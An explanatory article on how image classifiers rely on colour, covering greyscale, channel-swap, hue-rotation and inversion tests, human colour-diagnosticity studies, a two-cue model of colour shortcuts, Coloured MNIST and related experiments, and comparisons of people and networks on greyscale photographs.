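# Colour as a shortcut in image classifiers: tests with greyscale, recoloured and colour-inverted images

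## Colour in digital images and the ways to alter it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "strawberry", "lemon" or "bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on thousands or millions of labelled pictures. The labels identify what is in each picture, but not which features to use to recognise it. If the strawberries in the training pictures are red, a network can learn to recognise them by their shape, seed pattern, red colour, or some mixture of these, and may score about equally well on new pictures of the same kind whichever it uses.

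Altering the colours of a picture while keeping its content can help show how much a classifier relies on colour. For example, a photograph of a ripe strawberry could be turned into a grey copy, a copy with a blue berry, and a photographic negative. In the original, shape and colour both fit a strawberry. The grey copy has no colour, so a classifier has to use shape, texture and brightness to label it correctly. In the blue copy, the shape still fits a strawberry but the colour fits a blueberry better, so a classifier that associates strawberries with red may do worse on it than on the grey copy. The negative also has the wrong colour, a pale cyan, but it swaps light and dark as well, so bright seeds on darker skin become dark seeds on brighter skin. Either change could cause a classifier to fail on the negative.

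Several studies have used fruit in this way. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recoloured a red apple green and blue and passed the results through AlexNet, an early deep network. They concluded from this one apple that colour can strongly affect the predicted class in at least some cases. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, used red and blue strawberries to illustrate a design they adapted from human psychology for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard type of image classifier. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built 575 pairs of images, such as a red and a blue strawberry, to test models that answer questions about pictures.

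### Shortcuts and invariance

A colour shortcut is a colour cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where people use the model. If every bus in the training pictures comes from a city with yellow buses, yellow predicts "bus" in those pictures but not in London, where most buses are red. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on where people use the model as well as on the model itself. Redness is a fairly reliable sign of ripe strawberries almost anywhere, but it becomes a shortcut if a grower uses the classifier on unripe fruit.

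Colour shortcuts are harder to learn when objects with the same label differ in colour, as red and blue cars do. This variation is called intraclass colour change. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) suggest that the many colours of the birds in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, push a model towards ignoring colour to some extent. They inferred this from differences between data sets, which also differ in other ways, and did not test it by varying the birds' colours.

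A prediction is colour-invariant if it stays the same, within a stated tolerance, when only the image's colour changes, and colour-dependent otherwise. The tolerance is needed because a network's label probabilities nearly always shift slightly. The same terms apply to features, which are quantities the network computes from the image to arrive at a label. Neither property is good or bad in itself. A classifier that labels a strawberry "tomato" whatever its colour is colour-invariant but wrong, while one that uses yellow to tell lemons from limes is colour-dependent for a good reason.

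### Channels, luminance and contrast polarity

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue (RGB), usually from 0 to 255. The grid of numbers for one colour is called a channel. Three equal numbers make a grey, with black at (0, 0, 0) and white at (255, 255, 255). Hue and saturation describe the same colours in another way. Hue is the position on a colour circle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240, and saturation is the distance from grey.

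Luminance is the brightness of a pixel, computed as a weighted sum:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The International Telecommunication Union (2011) gives these weights in BT.601, its recommendation for digital television. Green has the largest weight and blue the smallest, roughly matching the eye's sensitivity, so pure yellow has a luminance of 225.9 and pure blue 29.1.

This sum is not luminance as a physicist would measure it, because stored pixel values are not proportional to emitted light. Charles Poynton, in *YUV and luminance harmful*, objects to using one name for both quantities, and the difference has practical effects. In *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal*, Vuong, Peissig and colleagues (2005) made negatives by subtracting each grey value from 255, and note that this lowers the negative's luminance on the screen. They add that an earlier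 study corrected for this and found similar results. For a classifier, which receives the stored numbers and no light, the weighted sum is more convenient.

Contrast polarity describes which side of an edge is lighter. A strawberry on a white plate is darker than the plate all the way round its edge. In the negative, the strawberry is lighter than the plate, but the position and outline of the edge do not change.

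### Five ways to alter a pixel

A dull red pixel with the values (120, 80, 70) has a luminance of 35.88 + 46.96 + 7.98, or about 90.8, and a hue of 12 degrees. The table gives the result of each alteration to this pixel, where x is the old value of a channel. Luminance is computed before rounding, except for the grey pixel.

| Version | Rule | New pixel | Luminance | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | (120, 80, 70) | 90.8 | 12° |
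| Greyscale | every channel becomes Y | (91, 91, 91) | 91.0 | none |
| Channel swap | (R, G, B) becomes (G, B, R) | (80, 70, 120) | 78.7 | 252° |
| Hue rotation | hue plus 180° | (70, 110, 120) | 99.2 | 192° |
| Inversion | 255 − x | (135, 175, 185) | 164.2 | 192° |
| Luminance-preserving reversal | 2Y − x | (62, 102, 112) | 90.8 | 192° |

The greyscale version has the same luminance values in all three channels because most networks take three-channel input. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, prepared their grey images this way, as did Singh and colleagues. The conversion removes hue and saturation, but some information about colour can survive in the brightness. For example, lemons are still lighter than plums in grey. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision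 Encoders*, therefore also equalised the histogram of each grey image, which spreads its brightness values more evenly over the available range.

Greyscale conversion can also weaken the edges that define shapes. A red berry pixel (220, 40, 50) and a green leaf pixel (60, 110, 50) differ by 160 in the red channel, but their luminances are 95.0 and 88.2, so the border between berry and leaf almost disappears in grey. If a classifier gets the grey image wrong, the lost edge may be a cause as well as the lost colour.

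A channel swap keeps a pixel's three values but assigns them to different channels. The order (G, B, R), which Singh and colleagues used, turns red into blue and green into red, producing a blue strawberry with reddish leaves. Luminance also changes, by an amount that depends on the colour, because the weights now apply to different values. The berry pixel above drops to 66.4 and the leaf pixel to 69.1, which makes the leaf the lighter of the two. Swaps therefore preserve most strong light–dark edges but can switch which side of a weak edge is lighter.

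Hue rotation shifts every hue by the same angle. The *adjust_hue* function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, converts the image to hue, saturation and value (HSV), shifts the hue around the circle and converts back. Value is the largest of the three channel numbers. Rotation preserves saturation and value but can change luminance, which rises from 90.8 to 99.2 in the example. The swap (G, B, R) is a rotation by 240 degrees. Both operations normally recolour the whole picture, including the background. Golovanevsky and colleagues instead changed the hue only inside the object's outline and kept its texture and shading, which rules out a strange background as the cause of an error.

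Inversion replaces each value x with 255 − x, or with 1 − x where the scale runs from 0 to 1. Since the luminance weights sum to 1, the pixel's luminance becomes 255 − Y, here 164.2. The hue moves to the opposite side of the circle, from 12 to 192 degrees. Luminance differences between neighbouring pixels keep their size but change sign, so every light–dark edge stays in place with its light and dark sides swapped.

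The luminance-preserving reversal separates these two effects. The rule 2Y − x can be written as Y − (x − Y), so it reverses each channel's departure from the luminance. The new pixel has the same hue as the negative and the same luminance as the original. However, strong colours can produce values outside the valid range, and clipping them changes the luminance. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), has a luminance of 76.2, and the rule gives its red channel a value of about −102. Clipping that to zero leaves (0, 152, 152), which has a luminance of about 107. The same problem would affect much of the surface of a bright strawberry.

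Geirhos and colleagues carried out a more careful colour reversal. They measured the light from their monitor and converted each image to a colour space modelled on the responses of the human eye, with one luminance channel and two colour channels. They then multiplied the two colour channels by −1 and converted the image back. Only 0.34 per cent of pixel values needed clipping, by very small amounts. For a network, this reversal still changes more than colour, because the network receives red, green and blue separately, and an edge can change direction within one of those channels while its luminance contrast stays the same.

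A loss of accuracy on grey images reflects missing colour and any edges lost with it. Any further loss after a swap or rotation suggests that wrong colour harms accuracy more than missing colour does, provided that the shifts in luminance are small. A loss on negatives does not by itself show dependence on colour, because inversion also swaps light and dark. Negatives also differ more from ordinary photographs. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Singh and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and altered images, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.06 for grey images, 0.1 for swapped ones and 0.3 for negatives.

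Polarity can matter a great deal in face recognition, even without colour. *Contrast Negation and the Importance of the Eye Region for Holistic Representations* (Sormaz, Andrews and Young, 2013) describes a 1996 experiment by Kemp and colleagues that tested separately the two changes a colour negative makes, reversed luminance and reversed hue. Reversing luminance alone made people worse at recognising faces, but reversing hue alone did not. The 2013 study itself used grey photographs of famous people. Participants recognised 43.8 per cent of the faces in negative, counting only faces they knew from the normal photographs. Another group recognised 75.7 per cent when just the eye region was restored to normal polarity. Faces may be an extreme case, since Vuong and colleagues found that a mismatch in polarity impaired the matching of faces more than the matching of "Greebles", artificial objects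 that psychologists designed for such comparisons.

All of these tests assume that the correct label stays the same when an image's colours are altered. Hosseini and colleagues caution that this assumption may fail for negatives when a data set has many closely related classes. It may also fail for recoloured images. A lemon turned green is hard to tell from a lime, so a classifier that changes its answer has not obviously made a mistake.

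### Colour diagnosticity in human vision

Psychologists had long disagreed about whether colour helps people to recognise objects, and experiments had produced conflicting results. Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, argued that the answer depends on the object. They use "colour diagnosticity" to mean how strongly a colour is associated with an object and how well it distinguishes that object from others. Red is diagnostic of fire engines but not of cars. A class is colour-diagnostic if its members have a typical colour that helps to identify them.

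To measure this, they gave 30 students the names of 48 objects, with ten seconds to list three perceptual features of each, and afterwards asked for each object's typical colour. The highly diagnostic group consisted of the twelve objects whose colour was most often listed first and on whose typical colour at least 80 per cent of the students agreed. It included taxis, lemons and carrots. Some objects with a widely agreed colour did not qualify. For a chair, 90 per cent of the students gave brown as the typical colour, but none listed it among the three features, presumably because brown does little to separate chairs from tables. All of them gave red for a strawberry and 77 per cent listed it first, which left the strawberry just short of the top twelve.

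Another 36 students named pictures aloud, in colour and in grey. They named the diagnostic objects faster and more accurately in colour, and did equally well with the other objects in colour and in grey. A later task added pictures in wrong colours. In it, 30 students read a word and judged whether the next picture matched it. For diagnostic objects they took 612 milliseconds on average with the typical colour, 667 in grey and 718 with a wrong colour. For the other objects the times were 630, 635 and 662, and the differences were not statistically reliable. Tanaka and Presnell had chosen the other objects to be about as hard to recognise in grey as the diagnostic ones, so that a difference in how distinctive the shapes were would not explain the result.

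Therriault, Yaxley and Zwaan (2009), in *The role of color diagnosticity in object recognition and representation*, found the same order in naming times. They turned every photograph grey and then laid a translucent tint of the right or wrong colour over it, to limit differences in how visible the shape was. Their 84 students named colour-diagnostic objects in 891 milliseconds with the typical colour, 923 in grey and 986 with a wrong colour.

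Colour helps people recognise objects, but the effect is modest and varies between objects. In Tanaka and Presnell's experiments, only carrots, corn and lemons were consistently recognised faster in colour across tasks. Eight of their twelve diagnostic objects were fruit or vegetables, while most of the comparison objects were items such as tools and furniture, so the experiments cannot fully separate having a typical colour from being a natural object. A later meta-analysis, *The role of color in object recognition* (Bramão et al., 2011), pooled 35 experiments with 1,535 participants and found an average colour advantage of 0.28 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.43 in studies with colour-diagnostic objects and a marginal 0.18 in the others. The review also found that colour matters for recognising man-made objects, which suggests the effect is not limited to fruit and vegetables.

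Singh and colleagues borrowed the comparison of typical, grey and wrong colours from experiments on people, but the measurements cannot be compared directly. People in these experiments made few errors, and colour mostly changed their speed. A given network takes the same time over every picture, so accuracy is measured instead, and a difference of 50 milliseconds in people has no obvious equivalent in percentage points. If networks resemble people in how they use colour, removing it should reduce accuracy most for strawberries and lemons and hardly at all for cars. Singh and colleagues left that question to later work. An average over all classes can hide such a pattern, and networks of the same design may lose much of their accuracy in grey on a data set full of flowers but almost none on one full of vehicles.

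## Why colour helps or misleads: a simple model and experiments with planted colour cues

How much a classifier gains from colour depends on how well colour predicts the label compared with the rest of the image. A model with two classes and two cues is enough to calculate this gain exactly, and some of the image sets that researchers built to study colour closely match the model.

### A model with two cues

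Suppose a grower sorts two equally common varieties of berry. Variety A is usually red and pointed, and variety B is usually yellow and round. Colour matches the variety for 95 per cent of the berries, and shape matches it for 85 per cent. The cues are independent given the variety, so a yellow berry of variety A is no more likely than a red one to have the wrong shape.

A cue that matches the label with probability p multiplies the odds of the class it indicates by p/(1 − p). For independent cues the logarithms of these factors add up, so they work as weights:

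Colour: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

Shape: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

For a red, pointed berry, the log-odds of variety A are 2.94 + 1.73, or about 4.7, a probability of 99 per cent. For a red, round berry they are 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, or 77 per cent. Because colour has the larger weight, the more probable variety is always the one that colour indicates, and shape affects only how confident the classifier should be. The best possible classifier therefore follows colour whenever the cues disagree, and it is right 95 per cent of the time overall.

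The table gives the accuracy of this classifier, and of two simpler ones, when the colours change and the shapes do not.

| Classifier | Original colours | Colour removed | Random colours | Two colours exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the training data | 95% | 85% | 50% | 5% |
| Colour only | 95% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape only | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

When colour is removed, the colour term drops out of the sum and shape determines the answer. When red and yellow are exchanged, colour indicates the right variety for only 5 per cent of the berries, but the best classifier still gives the answer that colour indicates. On colour pictures, its answers are identical to those of a classifier that learned nothing about shape, and the two differ only on grey pictures. Accuracy on grey images therefore measures how well a classifier can do without colour, not how little it used colour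 when colour was available.

A real network may do worse on grey images than this model implies. Grey is also a colour, and in a network trained without grey berries it may shift the prediction towards one of the varieties instead of removing the colour term.

Let q be the share of berries whose colour matches their variety in the place where the grower uses the classifier. A classifier that uses only colour has an accuracy of q there, and one that uses only shape has an accuracy of 85 per cent. The colour classifier is therefore more accurate only when q is above 85 per cent. It is five points better when q is 90 per cent and five points worse when q is 80 per cent.

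Ignoring colour reduces accuracy only on the berries where the cues disagree, which are 18.5 in every 100. Colour gives the right label for 14.25 of these and shape for the other 4.25, so a colour-invariant classifier gets ten fewer berries right per 100 than one that uses colour. In general, the loss is the difference between the two match rates. It is greatest when shape hardly separates the classes, as with lemons and limes. If shape matches the label only half the time, a colour-invariant classifier does no better than chance, and using colour can add up to 50 percentage points of accuracy.

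A classifier that relies on colour is less accurate when q is lower than it was in training. One cause is intraclass colour change. If both varieties are red as often as yellow, q is 50 per cent and so is the accuracy. The same variation is harmless if the training berries also show it, because a cue that matches half the time has a weight of ln(1), which is zero. Even if colour matches 75 per cent of the time in training, its weight is only 1.10, less than that of shape, so the best classifier follows shape. Another cause is a change in the link between colour and variety. For example, if a supplier's variety A berries are yellow, q moves towards zero.

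Real objects usually have more than one usable feature besides colour. Suppose the seed pattern is another independent cue that is right 85 per cent of the time. Outline and seeds have a combined weight of 3.47, so they outweigh colour when they agree. The best classifier scores 96.5 per cent with the original colours, 85 per cent without colour and 73.5 per cent with the colours exchanged. Using colour then improves accuracy as long as colour matches the label more than half the time, because it mostly settles cases in which outline and seeds disagree. This is one reason not to expect accuracy to fall to 5 per cent on ordinary photographs, even for a network that does use colour.

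### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built Coloured MNIST, an image version of the two-cue model, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80 per cent of one training set, 90 per cent of another and only 10 per cent of the test set. Shape therefore predicts the label 75 per cent of the time in all three sets. Colour is the better cue in training, where it is right 85 per cent of the time on average, but it is wrong for 90 per cent of the test images.

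They trained small networks in three ways and reported the average accuracy over ten runs:

| Training | Accuracy on training sets | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, colour images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization, colour images | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

A network that followed colour alone would score 85 per cent in training and 10 per cent when the link between colour and label was reversed. The ordinary network's scores were close to these, so it relied on colour for most of its answers but not all. It scored above 85 per cent in training, possibly because it memorised some of the digits with flipped labels. Compared with the network trained on grey images, it scored about 14 points higher while the link held and about 56 points lower when the link was reversed.

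Without the flipped labels, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would be the weaker cue. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately made colour the better predictor, so the ordinary network reduced its training error by relying on it. The result is strong evidence that a network will use a colour shortcut that improves its training performance, but it is not evidence that networks favour colour over an equally predictive cue.

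Invariant risk minimization is a training method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same in every training set. Here, colour matches the label more often in one set than in the other, while shape matches it equally often in both, and the method can use this difference. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour, and shows that the method can miss the colour-invariant solution even in this simple case.

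### Colours that predict everything or nothing

In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) made two other sets of coloured digits. In ColorDataset1, each of the ten digits has its own pair of colours, so colour identifies the digit completely. The two colours in each pair are far apart, so a simple linear rule cannot separate one digit's colours from another's. In ColorDataset2, the colours come at random from the same palette and carry no information about the digit.

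They trained AlexNet on these images and then trained a second classifier on its internal activations to detect a given pair of colours. From the outputs of both, they calculated how far the colours were a necessary condition for a digit, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship. For the network trained on ColorDataset1, the colours of the digit 1 scored 0.86 as a necessary condition for the answer "1", and the absence of those colours scored 0.93 for the answer "0".

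These scores measure how strongly the network's answers are associated with colour, not how accurately it classifies recoloured digits. A high score is evidence that the network uses colour, but only if the sample images mix colours and digits freely. If every 1 in the sample has its usual colours, a network that uses only shape will also score highly. In a parallel experiment with captions written across photographs of cats and dogs, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili did use all four combinations of animal and caption.

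Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023), in *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, used colours that had no connection with the label. They made three versions of MNIST: one with only green digits, one with each digit randomly coloured red, green or blue, and one with a red, a green and a blue horizontal band in random order in each image. They did the same with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing and shoes. They then trained identical convolutional networks on each version and tested each network on all three.

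| Training images | Green | One random colour | Three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, green | 99% | 40% | 21% |
| MNIST, one random colour | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| MNIST, three bands | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, green | 91% | 49% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one random colour | 91% | 90% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three bands | 91% | 90% | 91% |

About a third of the test digits with one random colour are green, and the green-trained network should get 99 per cent of those right. Its overall accuracy was 40 per cent, so it must have got only about 10 per cent of the red and blue digits right, which is what guessing among ten digits would give. The same calculation for clothing gives about 28 per cent. The digit network also assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers, averaging about 0.94.

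The network depended on colour here but did not use it as a shortcut, since every digit was green and green could not help it tell a 3 from an 8. The dependence more likely arose because the red and blue channels were empty throughout training. Training does not adjust a connection whose input is always zero, so the network's filters for red and blue probably stayed close to their random starting values. Elavarthi and colleagues similarly suggest that a filter that extracts a shape in one colour may not extract it in another. A network can therefore do poorly on recoloured images because it has never seen certain colours, even if it does not use colour to choose between labels.

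Training on varied colours, as colour augmentation does, removed almost all of the loss. Architecture made less difference. Three standard networks trained on green digits scored between 39 and 49 per cent on digits of one random colour. Changing how the network rescales its internal activations helped somewhat more, raising the score on the three-band digits from 21 to 47 per cent at best.

### Why a network may prefer colour to an equally good cue

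In the two-cue model, a cue's influence depends only on how well it matches the label. In real networks, it also depends on how easy the cue is to learn. A network can tell red from green using a single pixel, but it has to compare many pixels to tell a square from an ellipse.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this with computer-drawn shapes on a black background. In their training images, colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the three classes perfectly. For example, every image in one class might show a small red square. The test images mixed these properties, so how a network classified a large red ellipse showed which cue it had learned. The researchers trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, ten times each. All three classified the mixed images overwhelmingly by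 colour, although ResNet-20 also learned the other cues to some extent. When colour was not among the cues, the networks relied mostly on size.

The networks could learn shape, since they did so when the training images mixed the properties and only shape predicted the label. Scimeca and colleagues then took networks that used shape, randomly shifted their weights and retrained them on the ambiguous images. The larger the shift, the more the networks switched to colour. Networks that initially used colour kept using it even after large shifts.

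Their explanation is that simple rules correspond to many more settings of a network's weights than complicated rules do, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. They measured simplicity roughly, by looking for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Networks preferred the cues in the same order. But this compares only four cues in one artificial data set, and the number of parameters stands in for a theoretical quantity that cannot be computed.

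Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found signs of the preference for colour before training. They drew images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours and passed them through networks with random weights. A linear classifier could identify the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, but it was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture. They then trained networks on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, colour could still be identified almost perfectly, but shape was harder to identify in some layers than before training. These results show what information a layer contains and do not prove that the network uses it, but they are consistent with what Scimeca and colleagues found in the networks' answers.

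A network can rely more on an easy cue than on a more accurate one that is harder to learn. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. The first half of each string contained an easy cue, and the second half contained a difficult cue that matched the label 90 per cent of the time. They varied how often the easy cue matched the label. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched only 80 per cent of the time. By the log-odds rule, the weights should have been 1.39 for the easy cue and 2.20 for the difficult one. The network had only 256 training examples, which may have been too few to learn the difficult cue well, but a photograph collection with few pictures per class can have the same problem.

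*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper defines shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the more available cue minus the statistically best classifier's reliance on that cue. This definition is useful because some reliance on a shortcut is often correct. In the berry example, the best classifier relies heavily on colour but has a shortcut bias of zero.

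Their mathematical analysis covers very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the hidden units are linear, making a cue more available has no effect on its relative influence. If they are rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input and are common in image classifiers, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *a*μ. The factor *a* is the strength of the cue's signal in the input, and μ is a measure of its predictivity, equal to 1.28 for a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time. The weaker of these two predictors therefore has more influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The derivation uses several approximations, so this number illustrates the trade-off but is not a forecast for real classifiers.

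Hermann and colleagues also tested the effect of area, using images of a circle and a square whose colours each gave a clue to the class. ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if that colour was the less reliable clue. Both clues were colours, so the difference came from area. This suggests that the colour of a large background could have more influence than the colour of a small object in front of it.

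*TextCAM* (2025) describes a classifier that clearly relied too heavily on colour. It was trained to label cubes, balls and cylinders whose colour matched their shape 90 per cent of the time. Removing the part of the network's internal features that carried colour raised accuracy on 300 validation images from 87.7 to 95.3 per cent. Colour was still a good predictor in these images, which had the same 90 per cent link as the training set, so an ideal classifier could not have improved by losing it.

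### How the preference changes during training

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) used a version of Coloured MNIST in which the digit always determines the label and colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time. Their network learned colour first, and the digit became the dominant feature later. They link this order to how much the pixel values vary with each feature. Colour accounted for 25.43 per cent of the variance in the images and the digit group for 16.61 per cent. The labels group the digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, which probably adds to the gap because the digits in a group have no common shape.

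By the end of training, the network had learned a good deal about shape. It scored 97.10 per cent on new images when each training step used the whole data set, and 98.06 per cent when each step used a batch of 128 images. Colour indicates the wrong class for about 10 per cent of such images, so the network must have classified at least 71 per cent of those correctly in the first case and 81 per cent in the second. Li and colleagues found that smaller batches weakened the colour shortcut, while adding random noise to the images strengthened it. They offer a theoretical explanation for both effects, but it assumes that separate parts of the network handle colour and shape. Their evidence for this assumption comes from one small network.

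A stronger link with the label may also make a cue easier to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut predicted the true label and found that more predictive shortcuts had higher measured availability. Predictivity and availability may therefore be harder to separate in practice than in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, who could set each one independently.

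### From planted cues to photographs

Planted colours are more uniform than natural ones and usually stronger cues. A digit in Coloured MNIST is pure red or pure green on black, while a real strawberry's colour varies with ripeness, shading and lighting. Experimenters also often weaken the competing shape cue by flipping labels or grouping digits arbitrarily. These experiments therefore show how networks can use colour, but not how often they use it this way in ordinary photographs. Differences in tissue stain between hospitals may be among the natural cues most similar to planted ones.

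The strength of the link between cue and label makes a large difference, at least for texture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid one of ten textures over each photograph in CIFAR-10 and varied how often the texture matched the label. They first trained simple classifiers on fixed image features, most of them from networks pretrained on other images, and tested them on photographs whose texture indicated the wrong class. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent when the training textures had matched the label only at chance level, 44.9 per cent when they had matched 75 per cent of the time and 11.4 per cent when they had always matched. Results from perfectly matched cues, like those of Scimeca and colleagues, may therefore greatly overstate the effect of cues that match the label less often in natural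 images.

Networks that Park and colleagues trained from scratch were much more vulnerable. Their accuracy on the conflicting images was 30.5 per cent after training with chance-level textures and 8.8 per cent after training with a 75 per cent match. The benefit of uninformative textures disappeared after one further pass through images with a highly predictive texture, which cut accuracy from 30.5 to 4.7 per cent. If colour behaves in the same way, a classifier that has learned to ignore it could pick up a colour shortcut when retrained on a small collection in which colour is strongly linked to class.

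Hermann and colleagues used more natural images from Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18 to tell land birds from water birds and varied how well the background predicted the answer. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much more than it would for a statistically ideal classifier. Removing the background's colour improved accuracy on these birds, which suggests that colour was part of the shortcut. Enlarging the bird or removing patches of the background also helped, so other properties of the background mattered too.

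## Accuracy on greyscale images

The simplest way to test whether a classifier depends on colour is to train it on colour photographs and then, without retraining it, compare its accuracy on a set of labelled colour images with its accuracy on greyscale copies of them. The pictures, labels and weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the answers comes from the conversion to greyscale.

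Relative accuracy is accuracy on the grey images divided by accuracy on the originals. A classifier that scores 90 per cent in colour and 81 per cent in grey has a relative accuracy of 0.90. The ratio makes it easier to compare classifiers that start from different levels, but it gives credit for lucky guesses. For example, the colour-only berry classifier in the two-cue model scored 95 per cent in colour and 50 per cent in grey. Its relative accuracy is 0.53, although it can only guess between the two varieties once the colour has gone. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, correct for this when they compare data sets with different numbers of classes:

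Corrected relative accuracy = (grey accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

The score is the share of a classifier's above-chance accuracy that remains when the images are greyscale, where chance is one divided by the number of classes. The colour-only classifier scores 0. The best classifier for the training data, whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent, scores 0.78.

### Comparing answers image by image

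A classifier can have the same accuracy in both runs and still change many of its answers. The table shows an invented example with five images. The numbers in brackets are the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer.

| Image | Answer in colour | Answer in grey | Effective invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | strawberry (0.9) | strawberry (0.4) | 0.60 |
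| Strawberry | strawberry (0.8) | tomato (0.6) | 0 |
| Tomato | strawberry (0.7) | tomato (0.5) | 0 |
| Lemon | lemon (0.9) | lemon (0.9) | 0.90 |
| Lime | lemon (0.5) | lemon (0.5) | 0.50 |

The classifier gets three of the five images right in colour and three right in greyscale, so its relative accuracy is 1. However, its answers changed for two of the images. In greyscale, it misclassified a strawberry that it had got right in colour, and correctly classified a tomato that it had mistaken for a strawberry.

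Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed effective invariance to measure such changes. An image scores zero if its predicted class changes. Otherwise its score is the geometric mean of the two confidences, √(p × p′), where p is the confidence on the original image and p′ the confidence on the altered one. A test set's score is the average over its images, here 0.40. The calculation does not use the correct labels, so it also works on unlabelled photographs.

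Deng and colleagues consider the drop in accuracy useful for studying a single model but less suitable for comparing several. They also object to counting only unchanged answers, because this ignores confidence. In the first row, for example, the classifier's answer stays the same but its confidence falls sharply. Effective invariance can be low even when nothing changes, as in the last row, where the score is only 0.50 because the classifier's confidence was low both times. A low score can therefore mean either that the classifier depends on colour or that the images are hard for it to classify, so it helps to report the share of unchanged answers as well.

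### People and networks on the same photographs

Burgert and colleagues compared people with twelve networks on 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories such as dogs, birds and ovens. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images in 1,000 classes, which most of the networks in this section were trained on. Twenty participants saw each photograph in one of five versions: the original, a greyscale one, or one of three with disrupted shape or texture. Nobody saw the same photograph twice. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. The participant then chose one of the 16 category names or "not clear".

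For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category, such as the many breeds of dog. They counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Observer | Accuracy on originals | Relative accuracy in grey | Accuracy in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
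| People | 96.9% | 0.999 | 96.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4% | 0.924 | 88.1% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 0.948 | 88.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0% | 0.969 | 91.1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92.9% | 0.977 | 90.8% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 0.984 | 92.1% |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 0.987 | 84.5% |
| MobileNetV3 | 88.1% | 0.859 | 75.7% |

People classified greyscale images almost as accurately as colour ones. Most of the networks lost a few per cent of their accuracy, and MobileNetV3, which has about a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters, lost 14 per cent. Other changes reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy far more. It lost 20.5 per cent when a filter smoothed away fine texture and 72.4 per cent when the researchers cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces.

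Relative accuracy can mislead without the absolute scores. The two versions of ResNet-50 score almost the same on grey images. Modern training raises the network's relative accuracy from 0.924 to 0.948, which suggests less dependence on colour, but the rise comes mainly from a lower score on colour images. EfficientNet has the highest relative accuracy of all the networks, yet it classifies fewer grey images correctly than either version of ResNet-50.

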